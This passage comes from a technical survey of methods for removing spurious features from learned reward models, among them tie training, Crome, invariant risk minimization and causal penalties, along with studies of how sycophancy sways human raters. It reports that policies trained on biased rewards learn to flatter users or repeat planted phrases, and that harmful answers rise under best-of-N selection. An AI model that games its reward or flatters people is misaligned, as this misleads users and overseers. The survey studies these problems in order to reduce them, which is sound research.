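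The safety gain is just as large without ties, so it comes entirely from the winner pairs. Ties with unrelated questions help on Chat Hard but slightly reduce the lead on reWordBench, which tests for spurious features more directly. The ties that help most on reWordBench compare two answers to the same relevant question. This is what we would expect if ties with unrelated questions leave some of the bias among relevant answers in place.

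Choosing the right attributes matters a lot. In another experiment, the reward model did much worse on RewardBench when the edits targeted emojis, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice instead of the attributes Gemini had named.

To test whether Crome was simply copying Gemini's judgement, Srivastava and colleagues asked Gemini to judge RewardBench directly. Gemini averaged 85.0%, and the reward model trained with its edits averaged 87.9%, so the edits conveyed more than Gemini's direct verdicts did. On safety, though, Gemini scored 86.3% and the reward model 87.0%, which is almost level. When Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits instead, the reward model scored 83.5% on safety and Gemma scored 86.1%. The safety gain may therefore come largely from the standards of the language model that wrote the edits.

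Generating the edits cost about $120, and training the reward model cost $300. Spending the $120 on more data for RRM would have achieved little, since 50% more data didn't change RRM's average.

### Length tests and best-of-N selection

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on the 761 RewardBench questions whose correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. Crome was right on 83.2% of them, RRM on 67.7% and the ordinary reward model on 63.5%. Crome's score rules out a strong preference for long answers, but a model with an unjustified preference for short answers would also do well. Fein and colleagues found such overcorrection in several newer reward models, so the test should also include questions whose correct answer is longer.

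On RewardBench 2, Crome beat RRM by only 1.6 points overall. It scored 9.5 points higher on factuality but 4.4 points lower on mathematics and 5.6 lower on precise instruction-following.

GPT-4 compared the answers that different reward models had picked in best-of-N selection. With 32 candidates per prompt, it rated Crome's pick better in 44.8% of cases, the ordinary reward model's pick better in 21.9%, and the two equal in the rest. Crome's results against RRM were almost the same.

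The safety results are less encouraging. WildGuardTest measures how often a policy gives a harmful answer to a harmful request.

| Candidates per prompt | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Srivastava and colleagues emphasise that Crome's advantage grows with the number of candidates. But the rate of harmful answers also grows with the number of candidates under every reward model, including Crome's. Selecting from more candidates still favours something correlated with harmful answers, and Crome only weakens the effect.

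The 2025 version also contains a proof that such edits can identify the causes of quality. It assumes that every attribute is either present or absent, that quality depends only on causal attributes and pairs of them, and that each edit changes exactly one causal attribute. With m edited examples, k causal attributes and ℓ spurious ones, one part of the error scales as √(log(k + ℓ)/m), so even a large number of unknown spurious attributes adds little to it. The proof also assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The global-warming edits break this assumption, since making the answer more accurate also made it longer, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious attributes change with the causal ones.

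### Why ties resist only spurious weights

Moya and colleagues analysed how DPO learns spurious weights and propose tie training as the remedy. They add pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and pick each winner at random.

For a small score difference Δ, the tie loss is approximately 0.69 + Δ²/8. In a linear model, Δ is β times the weighted sum of the feature differences. A perfect tie has no difference in causal features, so Δ = β w_s d_s, where w_s is the spurious weight and d_s is the difference in the spurious feature. The tie therefore adds a penalty of β² w_s² d_s²/8, which doesn't involve the causal weight. An ordinary penalty on large weights would shrink both the causal and spurious weights.

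We can see the effect in the earlier formula for the spurious weight. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data and T the average squared spurious difference among the ties. The formula becomes

w_s = (2/β) · (S_cc μ_s − S_cs μ_c) / (S_cc (S_ss + T(1 − α)/α) − S_cs²).

The ties increase only the denominator. Because their winners are picked at random, they don't add to μ_s, the average amount by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones in the spurious feature. If the same version always won, the ties would introduce a new bias.

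When β = 2, S_cc = S_ss = 1, S_cs = 0.5 and μ_c = μ_s = 0.4, both weights are 0.27 without ties. Adding as many ties as ordinary comparisons, with T = 1, lowers the spurious weight to 0.11 and raises the causal weight to 0.34. The causal weight rises because the model now uses accuracy to fit choices that it had partly fit using length.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that chose between invented hotels. A formula based on price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Features such as building age and lobby size did not affect quality but correlated with it in the training data. The ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality whose irrelevant features differed as much as possible.

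| Test data | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The improvement did not reduce accuracy on data like the training data. However, ties made up 70% of the training data in this experiment. For the neural networks whose accuracy had stayed near 25% when the shortcut reversed, training on a mixture with 25% ties raised accuracy to about 70%.

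### Choosing which ties to use

Training on many ties takes more compute. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ask which ties from a large pool are worth using. They point out that many added pairs remain even after filtering, both in RRM and in Kim, Oh and Lee's method, which uses counterfactual edits against length bias.

They measure a model's reliance on spurious features by E, the average squared contribution of those features to the score differences between answers. For a tie j, they calculate how much E would fall if training included it:

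A_j = (β/2N) · tanh(m_j/2) · ⟨∇E, K⁻¹ d_j⟩.

N is the number of ordinary comparisons, d_j lists the spurious differences between the two tied answers, and m_j is the difference between the current model's scores for them. The factor tanh(m_j/2) measures how strongly the tie affects the model. It is zero when the model scores the answers equally and levels off when the scores are far apart.

The last factor gives the direction of the tie's effect. ∇E is the direction in which E rises fastest, and K measures how strongly the ordinary comparisons resist changes in the spurious weights after the causal weights have readjusted. If this factor has the opposite sign to m_j, adding the tie makes the model rely more on spurious features. Moya and colleagues retrained linear models with one extra tie at a time, and the formula correctly predicted the direction of the change for 99.8% of the ties.

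Computing K for a language model takes a lot of compute, and computing ∇E requires knowing the spurious features. A simpler alternative is to use the ties with the largest |m_j|, which only requires scoring both answers. If the spurious differences in the pool are normally distributed with the same correlations as in the training data, the expected value of A_j is proportional to m_j · tanh(m_j/2). A tie with a score difference of 2 should then help about 76 times as much as one with a difference of 0.2.

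Moya and colleagues tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, and reversed the spurious correlations in the test data. The first task was a new version of the hotel choice, in which each tie compared the winning hotel's profile with a copy that had seven irrelevant fields replaced by those of another hotel. In the second task, the safer of two answers was always better, but in the training data it also usually contained more emojis. Each tie compared the safer answer with a copy that had no emojis.

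With 500 ties, the simpler rule gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. On emojis it gave 68.4%, compared with 59.3%. It did better with 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis than random choice did with 750. The simpler rule did about as well as the full formula on hotels and better on emojis, so the formula's extra computation brought no benefit. In both tasks, the advantage over random choice shrank as the selection approached the whole pool.

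### Labels that nobody gave

No person judges the added pairs in any of these methods. RRM applies a rule that any answer to the prompt beats any answer to another prompt. In Crome, language models name the attributes, write the edits and check them. Even Crome's original comparisons, which come from UltraFeedback, are based on ratings by GPT-4, although Srivastava and colleagues call the dataset human preference data.

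In the hotel experiments, the labels are correct because a formula defines what the rater wants. When the raters are people, Moya and colleagues have to assume that changing spurious features doesn't change the raters' preferences. That is true by definition, but a developer still has to know which features are spurious. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people were indifferent to flattery on average but usually preferred lists, so labeling an answer with a list and one without as a tie would train the reward model to mispredict their choices.

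Labeling two off-topic answers as a tie involves a different assumption, that nothing else about them matters. Someone who asks about computer cables and gets two essays about a play might well prefer the shorter essay, or the one that isn't rude, but RRM treats any such preference as an artifact. The method also can't isolate features that exist only in relation to the prompt. For instance, agreement with the user's opinion usually disappears when the prompt changes, so these ties can't directly teach a reward model to ignore it.

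Crome's pairs with a labeled winner can be wrong too. Crome always labels the more concise answer as the winner when an edit changes conciseness, but raters may want a short summary and a long story. Gemini chooses the attributes separately for each question, which should help, but nobody has shown that it chooses the attributes people respond to.

Mistaken ties can also weaken the causal weights. If shortening an answer removes a useful fact, the two versions differ in completeness as well as length, and labelling them equal penalises the weights on both. Moya and colleagues found that near-ties still work, but the spurious differences in their near-ties were much larger than the causal ones.

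Filtering can increase the share of wrong labels. RRM and Crome keep the pairs on which an ordinary reward model's prediction differs from the assigned label, and sometimes the two differ because the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the ties are false, and the reward model's prediction is far from a tie for 80% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. False ties then make up about 17% of the pairs that pass the filter. The low-compute rule in *Selective Tie Learning* has the same weakness, because it selects the ties that the current model scores most unequally. The hotel experiment can't reveal this weakness because its ties are exact. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

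The few checks on edited pairs are small or indirect. The human reviewer in Ravuru and Srivastava's study approved nearly all the edits, but those were for classifying sentence pairs, where the right answer is much clearer than in a comparison of two essays. On held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, Crome was right 74.0% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary reward model (74.6%) or RRM (75.2%). We would expect a small loss if Crome had stopped using correlations that still hold in that data, but mistaken labels could also cause it, and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings can't show which explanation is right.

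People could check the labels with little effort, because they would need only a sample of the roughly 150,000 pairs that Crome added to UltraFeedback. For each type of tie, a developer could show raters 200 pairs, which is usually enough to detect a 60–40 preference. Raters would see the original question and the two versions in random order. The sample should cover different kinds of task, because opposite preferences on different tasks could cancel out in the overall result.

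## Can comparing environments find the features that matter?

To build a tie, a developer has to know which features are spurious. Comparing data environments might remove that need. If people judge answers the same way wherever the answers come from, a causal feature should predict approval in the same way in every environment. A spurious feature predicts approval only because of who wrote the answers or how they were collected, so its link to approval will often change between environments. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives a regression example in which one variable generates the outcome. Only the regression on that variable keeps the same coefficient in every environment, although a model using every available correlation would have lower training error.

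Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues introduced in 2019, turns this idea into a training objective.

### One predictor for every environment

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the objective as a problem with two levels. A network Φ turns each input into features, and a simple predictor w turns the features into a score. If R^e is the average loss in environment e, the problem is

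minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimises R^e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e,

where w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. The outer level asks for a low total loss. The inner level requires w to be the best predictor in each environment separately, so that refitting it to any one of them would bring no improvement. If the best weight on length is 2.9 in one environment and 1.1 in another, no single weight satisfies both, and Φ has to drop length.

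This is hard to solve, because every change to Φ changes the best w in every environment. Engineers therefore usually let Φ produce the score itself, multiply it by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and add a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ (dR^e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

For a reward model, R^e is the average Bradley–Terry loss in environment e. The derivative shows whether stretching or shrinking all the scores would lower that loss. The penalty is zero if rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in any environment. λ is the weight given to the penalty.

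### Two environments with numbers

Suppose raters who judge only accuracy compare pairs of answers, half the pairs from source A and half from source B. The reward model has a signal of accuracy that picks the winner in 80% of pairs from either source. The longer answer wins in 95% of pairs from source A and 75% from source B. The accuracy signal's errors are unrelated to the errors made by picking the longer answer.

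In the pooled data, the longer answer wins 85% of the time, so length looks like a better guide than the accuracy signal. Ordinary training gives length a weight of 1.73 (the log-odds of 85%) and the accuracy signal a weight of 1.39.

A model that uses length alone predicts that the longer answer will win 85% of the time. The derivative is the longer answer's lead in score times the gap between the predicted and actual win rates, or 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.95) = −0.17 in source A and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.75) = +0.17 in source B. The scores would fit the data better if they were stretched in source A and shrunk in source B. The penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives, 0.060.

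| Features used | Total loss | Penalty before multiplying by λ | Objective with λ = 100 | Accuracy when the longer answer wins only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and accuracy signal | 0.64 | 0.016 | 2.25 | 10% |
| Length only | 0.85 | 0.060 | 6.86 | 10% |
| Accuracy signal only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 80% |

The model with both features always follows length when the two conflict, so it does as badly as length alone when the correlation reverses. The IRM objective favors the stable feature, although this lowers accuracy on the training sources from 85% to 80%. Apart from setting both weights to zero, no other pair of weights brings the penalty to zero in both sources. But λ has to be large, because below about 22 the model with both features still has the lowest objective of the three.

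If the longer answer had won 85% of the time in both sources, length would have passed too. IRM can reject only what varies.

### What could serve as an environment?

Source models are probably the safest choice of environment for preference data. If the same raters compare answers from several language models to the same prompts, the raters' way of judging stays fixed, while the link between length and accuracy can differ from model to model. This works less well if the language models learned from one another's outputs and share a style.

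Topics, dates and groups of raters are riskier as environments, because people's wishes may change along with the spurious correlations. Readers want short summaries and long stories, and they may tire of a style they liked two years ago. *CIRR* (2025), a study of recommender systems, uses time periods and users' activity levels as environments. It assumes that users have stable preferences that remain predictive in all of them, and does not claim formal causal identification.

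Natural environments may also differ too little. In two of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues measured, the longer answer won 55.7% and 63.1% of the time. At those rates, the penalty on a length-only model would be about 150 times smaller than in the example above, so λ would need to be much larger to have the same effect.

A feature can be stable across environments without causing approval. For example, if knowledgeable writers give longer answers, and do so to the same degree in every environment, length will predict approval equally well in all of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the equations in their analysis hold whether a feature causes the label or the label causes the feature.

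### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a simple case with unlimited data from each of E environments. Every input has some invariant features, whose link to the label is the same in every environment, and d_e environmental features, whose link to the label varies. If Φ can only combine these features linearly, then under mild conditions the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features when E > d_e. When E ≤ d_e, there is generally a solution that satisfies the constraint and relies on environmental features, but has a lower loss than the solution that uses only invariant features.

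A spurious combination of features can look invariant even when its parts do not. Suppose the winning answer's average lead over the loser is 0.8 in length and 0.2 in headings in one environment, and 0.2 and 0.8 in another. The leads vary independently around these averages with a variance of 1. Neither feature is stable by itself, but their sum has an average lead of 1.0 and a variance of 2 in both environments, so its best weight is the same in both (2 × 1.0/2 = 1). IRM would therefore accept "length plus headings" as an invariant feature. A third environment with average leads of 0.5 and 0.3 would show that it isn't, because the best weight there is 0.8.

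The earlier example had one spurious feature, so two environments were just enough. With 50 spurious features, a developer would need 51 environments, and texts can differ in far more than 50 ways.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that having many training environments no longer helps. They construct a predictor that ignores environmental features for inputs close to the training environments and uses all the features everywhere else. Inputs far from the training environments are so rare in training that they barely affect the penalty. With 100 environmental features, their formula allows a predictor that departs from the ideal one on at most about four training inputs in a million. In a new environment far enough from the old ones, the predictor uses all the features on nearly every input, as an ordinary model would. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough,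 it can be wrong about 97% of the time.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training would find it. Still, it removes the guarantee for neural networks unless the training environments cover nearly the whole range of possible ones, and in that case Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well.

Finding the invariant features can also take too long, even when the data are sufficient to identify them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct cases that an exhaustive search could solve but no fast algorithm can, under a standard kind of hardness assumption. They also find that, for one type of shift, the number of samples needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ, so halving γ quadruples the number.

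### Shortcuts planted in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested the gradient penalty on text classifiers. They froze a small language model, DistilBERT, and trained only a linear layer on top of it, with or without the penalty. Each experiment had two training environments and one shortcut. In one design, the shortcut was an inserted token that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test.

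They created shortcuts in three ways on each of three datasets. In the dataset closest to reward modelling, the task is to predict whether readers voted an Amazon book review helpful.

| How the shortcut arose | Ordinary training, usual data | IRM, usual data | Ordinary training, reversed shortcut | IRM, reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label determined the token | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
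| A hidden variable influenced both | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Selection of the examples | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |

Across all nine combinations, IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points when the shortcut reversed, and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points on data like the training data. The gains tended to be larger when the two environments differed more. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the environments identical, IRM did no better than ordinary training.

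They also used a natural correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and reversed the correlation in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%, but for attorneys and paralegals it rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

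A third test added actors' names to film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman to positive ones and Adam Sandler to negative ones. A misleading name lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 18.6 points. The drop was 14.6 points with λ = 10 and 4.9 with λ = 100, though errors on positive and negative reviews partly cancel in the last figure. The larger penalty also reduced accuracy on the whole test set from 73.9% to 70.4%. The language model had already learned associations with the names, so suppressing them probably removed useful information too.

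These experiments use a linear layer, one designed shortcut and two environments that differ in that shortcut, which is close to the conditions under which the linear theory predicts success. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and more when researchers built them around a known bias. A developer who can build such environments already suspects the bias, which removes part of IRM's appeal.

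### Invariance in learned rewards

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applies the IRM penalty itself to learned rewards. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and treats each expert as an environment. In the simplest version, the penalty for an expert is the squared difference between the average features of that expert's trajectories and the averages the learned reward predicts. This discourages the network from using features that only some experts display.

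In a grid world, three groups of experts reached the same corner by different routes, with far more demonstrations of one route than of the others. Ordinary training overfitted to these demonstrations, while the penalised reward took all three routes into account. Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for five simulated walking or running robots, changed the robots' physics and trained new policies. When they changed body mass, the penalised rewards improved performance on three robots and did not hurt it on the other two. The researchers chose the penalty weight separately for each robot, which favours the method. The "experts" were trained policies with random noise added to their actions.

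Methods for language-model rewards have adopted the aim of invariance without using the IRM objective. DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), is the closest to IRM because it compares domains. It starts with human preferences in one domain, such as English, and unlabelled text in another, such as Korean. A critic network estimates the distance between the two domains' embeddings, the lists of numbers the language model uses to represent text. The language model learns to reduce that distance while a reward head learns from the English preferences. The developer doesn't have to name a spurious feature.

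Wu and Choudhury report four kinds of transfer:

| From | To | Ordinary reward model | DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Clean text | Noisy internet text | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| Ten labelled examples | Full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Fragments of student arguments | Whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 |

The last row gives rank correlations with human scores. A simpler baseline reached 0.562 and a model trained on labelled essays reached 0.855, so DIAL closed little of the gap between the two.

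A toy task tested spurious rewards directly. The model had to find the odd one out among five foods. In the labelled data, the other four always came from one fixed category, such as fruit. A model trained only on those data learned to pick whatever was not a fruit, and did about as well as chance on other categories. DIAL learned the intended rule. But Wu and Choudhury point out that matching embeddings can also go wrong. If the labelled task is to find a vegetable among fruits and the new task is to find a fruit among vegetables, the model could match fruits with vegetables and keep the rule "not a fruit".

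DIAL makes the features similar in both domains, whereas IRM requires the link between features and labels to be similar. The adversarial model that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested on HH-RLHF was also designed to remove traces of where a text came from, but it failed when no mismatched examples were available.

### Making scores independent of a named feature

The causal reward method in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires the developer to name the spurious feature, such as length. It sorts answers into bins by that feature and adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. The penalty is λ times the sum, over every pair of bins, of the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between the two bins' score distributions. If short and long answers have the same distribution of scores, the penalty is zero.

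Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for a score that wouldn't change if the feature did. It is necessary only if nothing else links the feature to quality. As in the example used to explain RATE, a reward model that ignores length can still give long answers higher average scores, because more of them are accurate. The penalty would apply to such a model even though it has no length bias, and would push it towards marking down long answers.

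A second version of the method compares chosen answers only with chosen ones, and rejected answers only with rejected ones. This should help because long and short answers that were both chosen are likely to be closer in quality. To test both versions, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a policy on each reward model and sampled 50 answers per prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67% of the prompts. That share fell to 62.64% with the basic penalty and 19.78% with the second version.

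That version did less well on a film-review task in which every positive training review was linked to one concept. For reviews that mention comedy, it reduced a measure of concept bias from 20.1 to 8.0, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.4%. The basic penalty reduced the bias only to 12.4 but raised accuracy to 89.5%.

PRISM, by Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handles several named features together. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The loss has two additions:

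loss = average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ (correlation of r with each feature)².

K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar values of the named features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it gives more weight in training to pairs in which the shortcuts can't explain the choice. The effect must be small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For two answers with equal scores, it increases the gradient on the scores by at most 5%. The last term discourages any correlation between the score and the features, so it has the same weakness as the penalty on bins. Helpfulness is also a strange feature to include, since it is much of what a reward model should measure.

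PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base model and 87.0% for the best rival method that Ye and colleagues list. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content and style, its average of 71.0% was the highest of 13 models. On the hardest third of that benchmark it scored 46.9%, worse than guessing, while another model reached 53.0%. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but it was trained to avoid those correlations, and avoiding them doesn't show that the scores track quality.

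### Separating features without naming them

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the embedding of a prompt and answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, without using environments or named features. The reward head takes only the causal part as input. An adversary is trained to predict people's choices from the non-causal part, and the network is trained to make it fail. Another component must reconstruct the original embedding from both parts, so that the split doesn't discard information.

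It isn't clear why this should remove a spurious feature. If length predicts people's choices, the adversary will remove length from the non-causal part, so it can only go in the causal part. Even so, the factored model did better than an ordinary reward model in tests. In one test, "Sure, here is the response:" preceded 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, but appeared at random in the test data. The ordinary model's accuracy on dialogues fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while the factored model's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%. Without the planted phrase, the factored model's lead on dialogues from other datasets was smaller (62.3% against 59.7%). *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) likewise tries to isolate hidden variables free of bias before training the reward model.

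Causal decomposition relies on the prompt instead. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's embedding from an answer. Each prompt had four answers by different writers, so the decoder learned to use what the answers shared and ignore individual style. A large reconstruction error suggests that an answer has little to do with the prompt. They trained the reward model so that its score would, in theory, equal the ordinary score minus a multiple of this error.

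The error was smaller for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. It did not distinguish chosen from rejected answers (48.7%), so it carries information about style and relevance that the preference labels don't.

| RewardBench, 9-billion-parameter model | Ordinary | RRM | Causal decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
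| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| All pairs | 83.22% | 85.93% | 86.83% |

The gain from 83.22% to 86.83% weights every pair equally, and the average of the four categories rose less, from 83.09% to 85.42%. With a model of 2 billion parameters, RRM scored higher over all pairs (75.5% against 74.5%). Lu and colleagues expect some loss on safety, because a good refusal departs from what the prompt asked for. They turn the adjustment off for the most extreme 7% of training pairs. An answer can also be on topic but false, and the reconstruction error doesn't measure whether it is true.

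| Method | What should stay the same | Compares environments? | Spurious feature named beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Best predictor for every expert | Yes | No |
| DIAL | Distribution of embeddings in two domains | Yes | No |
| Causal rewards | Distribution of scores across values of a feature | No | Yes |
| PRISM | Scores, when any of several features changes | No | Yes |
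| Factored representations | Score, when the "non-causal" part changes | No | No |
| Causal decomposition | Prompt content shared by different answers | No | No |

Only the method in the first row is a form of invariant risk minimization (IRM). Ye and colleagues explain that reward modellers have avoided IRM because they assume it needs data with labels for the spurious features, which are hard to get for human preferences. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that IRM doesn't need those labels, but it still needs environments in which the correlations differ. Preference datasets could often supply candidate environments, because many record which language model wrote each answer.

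### When groups want different things

IRM treats any difference between environments as a sign that a feature is spurious. If the environments are groups of people, the difference may reflect what they want. Suppose experts choose the more technical of two otherwise identical answers 70% of the time, and beginners choose it 30% of the time. Technical language affects approval in both groups, with a weight of 0.85 for experts and −0.85 for beginners. IRM would drop it, and the reward model would then wrongly predict an even split for both groups.

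Ovinnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all their experts share one true task goal, though each may also have personal preferences. Their method is meant to recover the goal and discard the preferences. That is reasonable for a robot that has to walk forward, but people who use a chatbot have no such common goal, and their personal preferences are part of what a reward model should learn.

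Groups of raters can look different even when they want the same thing. If careful raters pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time and hurried raters 70%, the best weight on accuracy is 2.2 for the careful group and 0.85 for the hurried group. The penalty would count this difference against accuracy, even though accuracy is all that either group cares about.

A developer could tell the reward model each rater's group and look for invariance only across source models within each group. The reward model could then weight technical language differently for experts and beginners, while the penalty would still apply to any feature whose weight depended on the source model. This takes a lot more data. By the linear theory, ten groups and 50 spurious features would require 51 source models for each group, or 510 combinations of group and source model.

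Asking both experts and beginners interventional queries about technical language could resolve this case with far fewer comparisons. If each group split evenly between the two versions, the difference in the original data came from the answers they happened to see, and IRM correctly discarded the feature. If the experts still chose the technical version 70% of the time and the beginners 30%, the reward model should keep the feature and give it a different weight for each group.

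## What if people approve for reasons they would not endorse?

People may approve of an answer because it flatters them, sounds confident or is long. If so, a reward model that rewards those features has correctly learned causes of approval, and even a perfect interventional query would only confirm their effect.

### Two answers with the same facts

Suppose a developer writes two answers to a question about mortgages. Both give the same facts in the same order, but one also calls the question unusually thoughtful. Of 200 randomly chosen raters, 65% prefer the answer with praise. That figure is invented. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the flattering version only about half the time.

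The standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the preference, and the two versions differed only in the praise. Praise therefore adds ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points, on the Bradley–Terry scale. A reward model that learns this number predicts the raters' preferences correctly. But a policy trained against it with β = 0.1 would go from praising the question in 10% of its answers to praising it in 98%, although 35% of the raters preferred the plain version.

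The developer still can't call the effect a bias without a standard for how the raters should have judged. One possible standard is the question they were asked. If the developer asked which answer was more accurate, the two answers were tied and the 65% is a mistake, but if the question was which answer people would rather receive, the 65% may be a true report of what they like. Many rating tasks ask which answer is more helpful, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean supportive has made no mistake by choosing the answer with praise.

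Another possible standard is what the raters endorse. The developer tells the raters that praise swayed their choices and asks whether praise should count. If most say no, the developer has grounds to label the pair a tie, even though the raters' choices were not tied. The reward model will then predict their choices less accurately, as the developer intends.

People's approval can also fail to reflect something they would endorse. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes between chatbots that search the web. Irrelevant citations were associated with users' preferences almost as strongly as citations that supported the answer's claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), and citations that contradicted the claims had no significant association. These results are observational, not experimental. Most users would presumably agree that a citation should support its claim, yet a reward model trained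 on their votes would hardly learn this.

### Do these features really sway people?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts an early study in which Sharma and colleagues labelled features of the answers in HH-RLHF, an existing preference dataset, and used regression to show that people tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. The newer paper examined three datasets and found a weaker pattern. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

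Randomised studies give better evidence of cause. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such studies, with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, people read about a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then saw an AI response that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In the second, people discussed a conflict of their own with an AI. Participants in both studies rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. Those responses also made participants more certain that they, or the narrator, had been right. They reduced participants' willingness to repair the relationship by 28% in the first study and 10% in the second.

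The two kinds of response differed in their verdict on the conflict, so the comparison did not test flattery alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, isolated it better by giving three AI systems the same instructions on tone and formatting. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. After short conversations with all three, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective.

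The majority didn't obviously make a mistake, since it is reasonable to want to feel understood. But in a separate survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, people said they valued emotional support much less from an AI than from someone close to them. The majority's choice therefore didn't quite match what people said they wanted from an AI.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar gap when they randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. On a truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. But people rated the accurate version lower for respect (3.66 out of 5, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic) and for satisfaction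 (3.76, against 4.41 for the unmodified model). These discussions were about matters of opinion, so nobody was rejecting a more accurate answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't separate agreement from warmth of tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the unmodified model, which suggests that approval doesn't keep rising with agreement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people's trust in the AI and their view of its competence rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell as they became sycophantic. An interventional query that compares only two of these levels could therefore find a positive or a negative effect, depending on which two. The kind of flattery also matters, since *The Social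 Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates excitement, which goes with favourable views of an AI, from obsequiousness, which doesn't.

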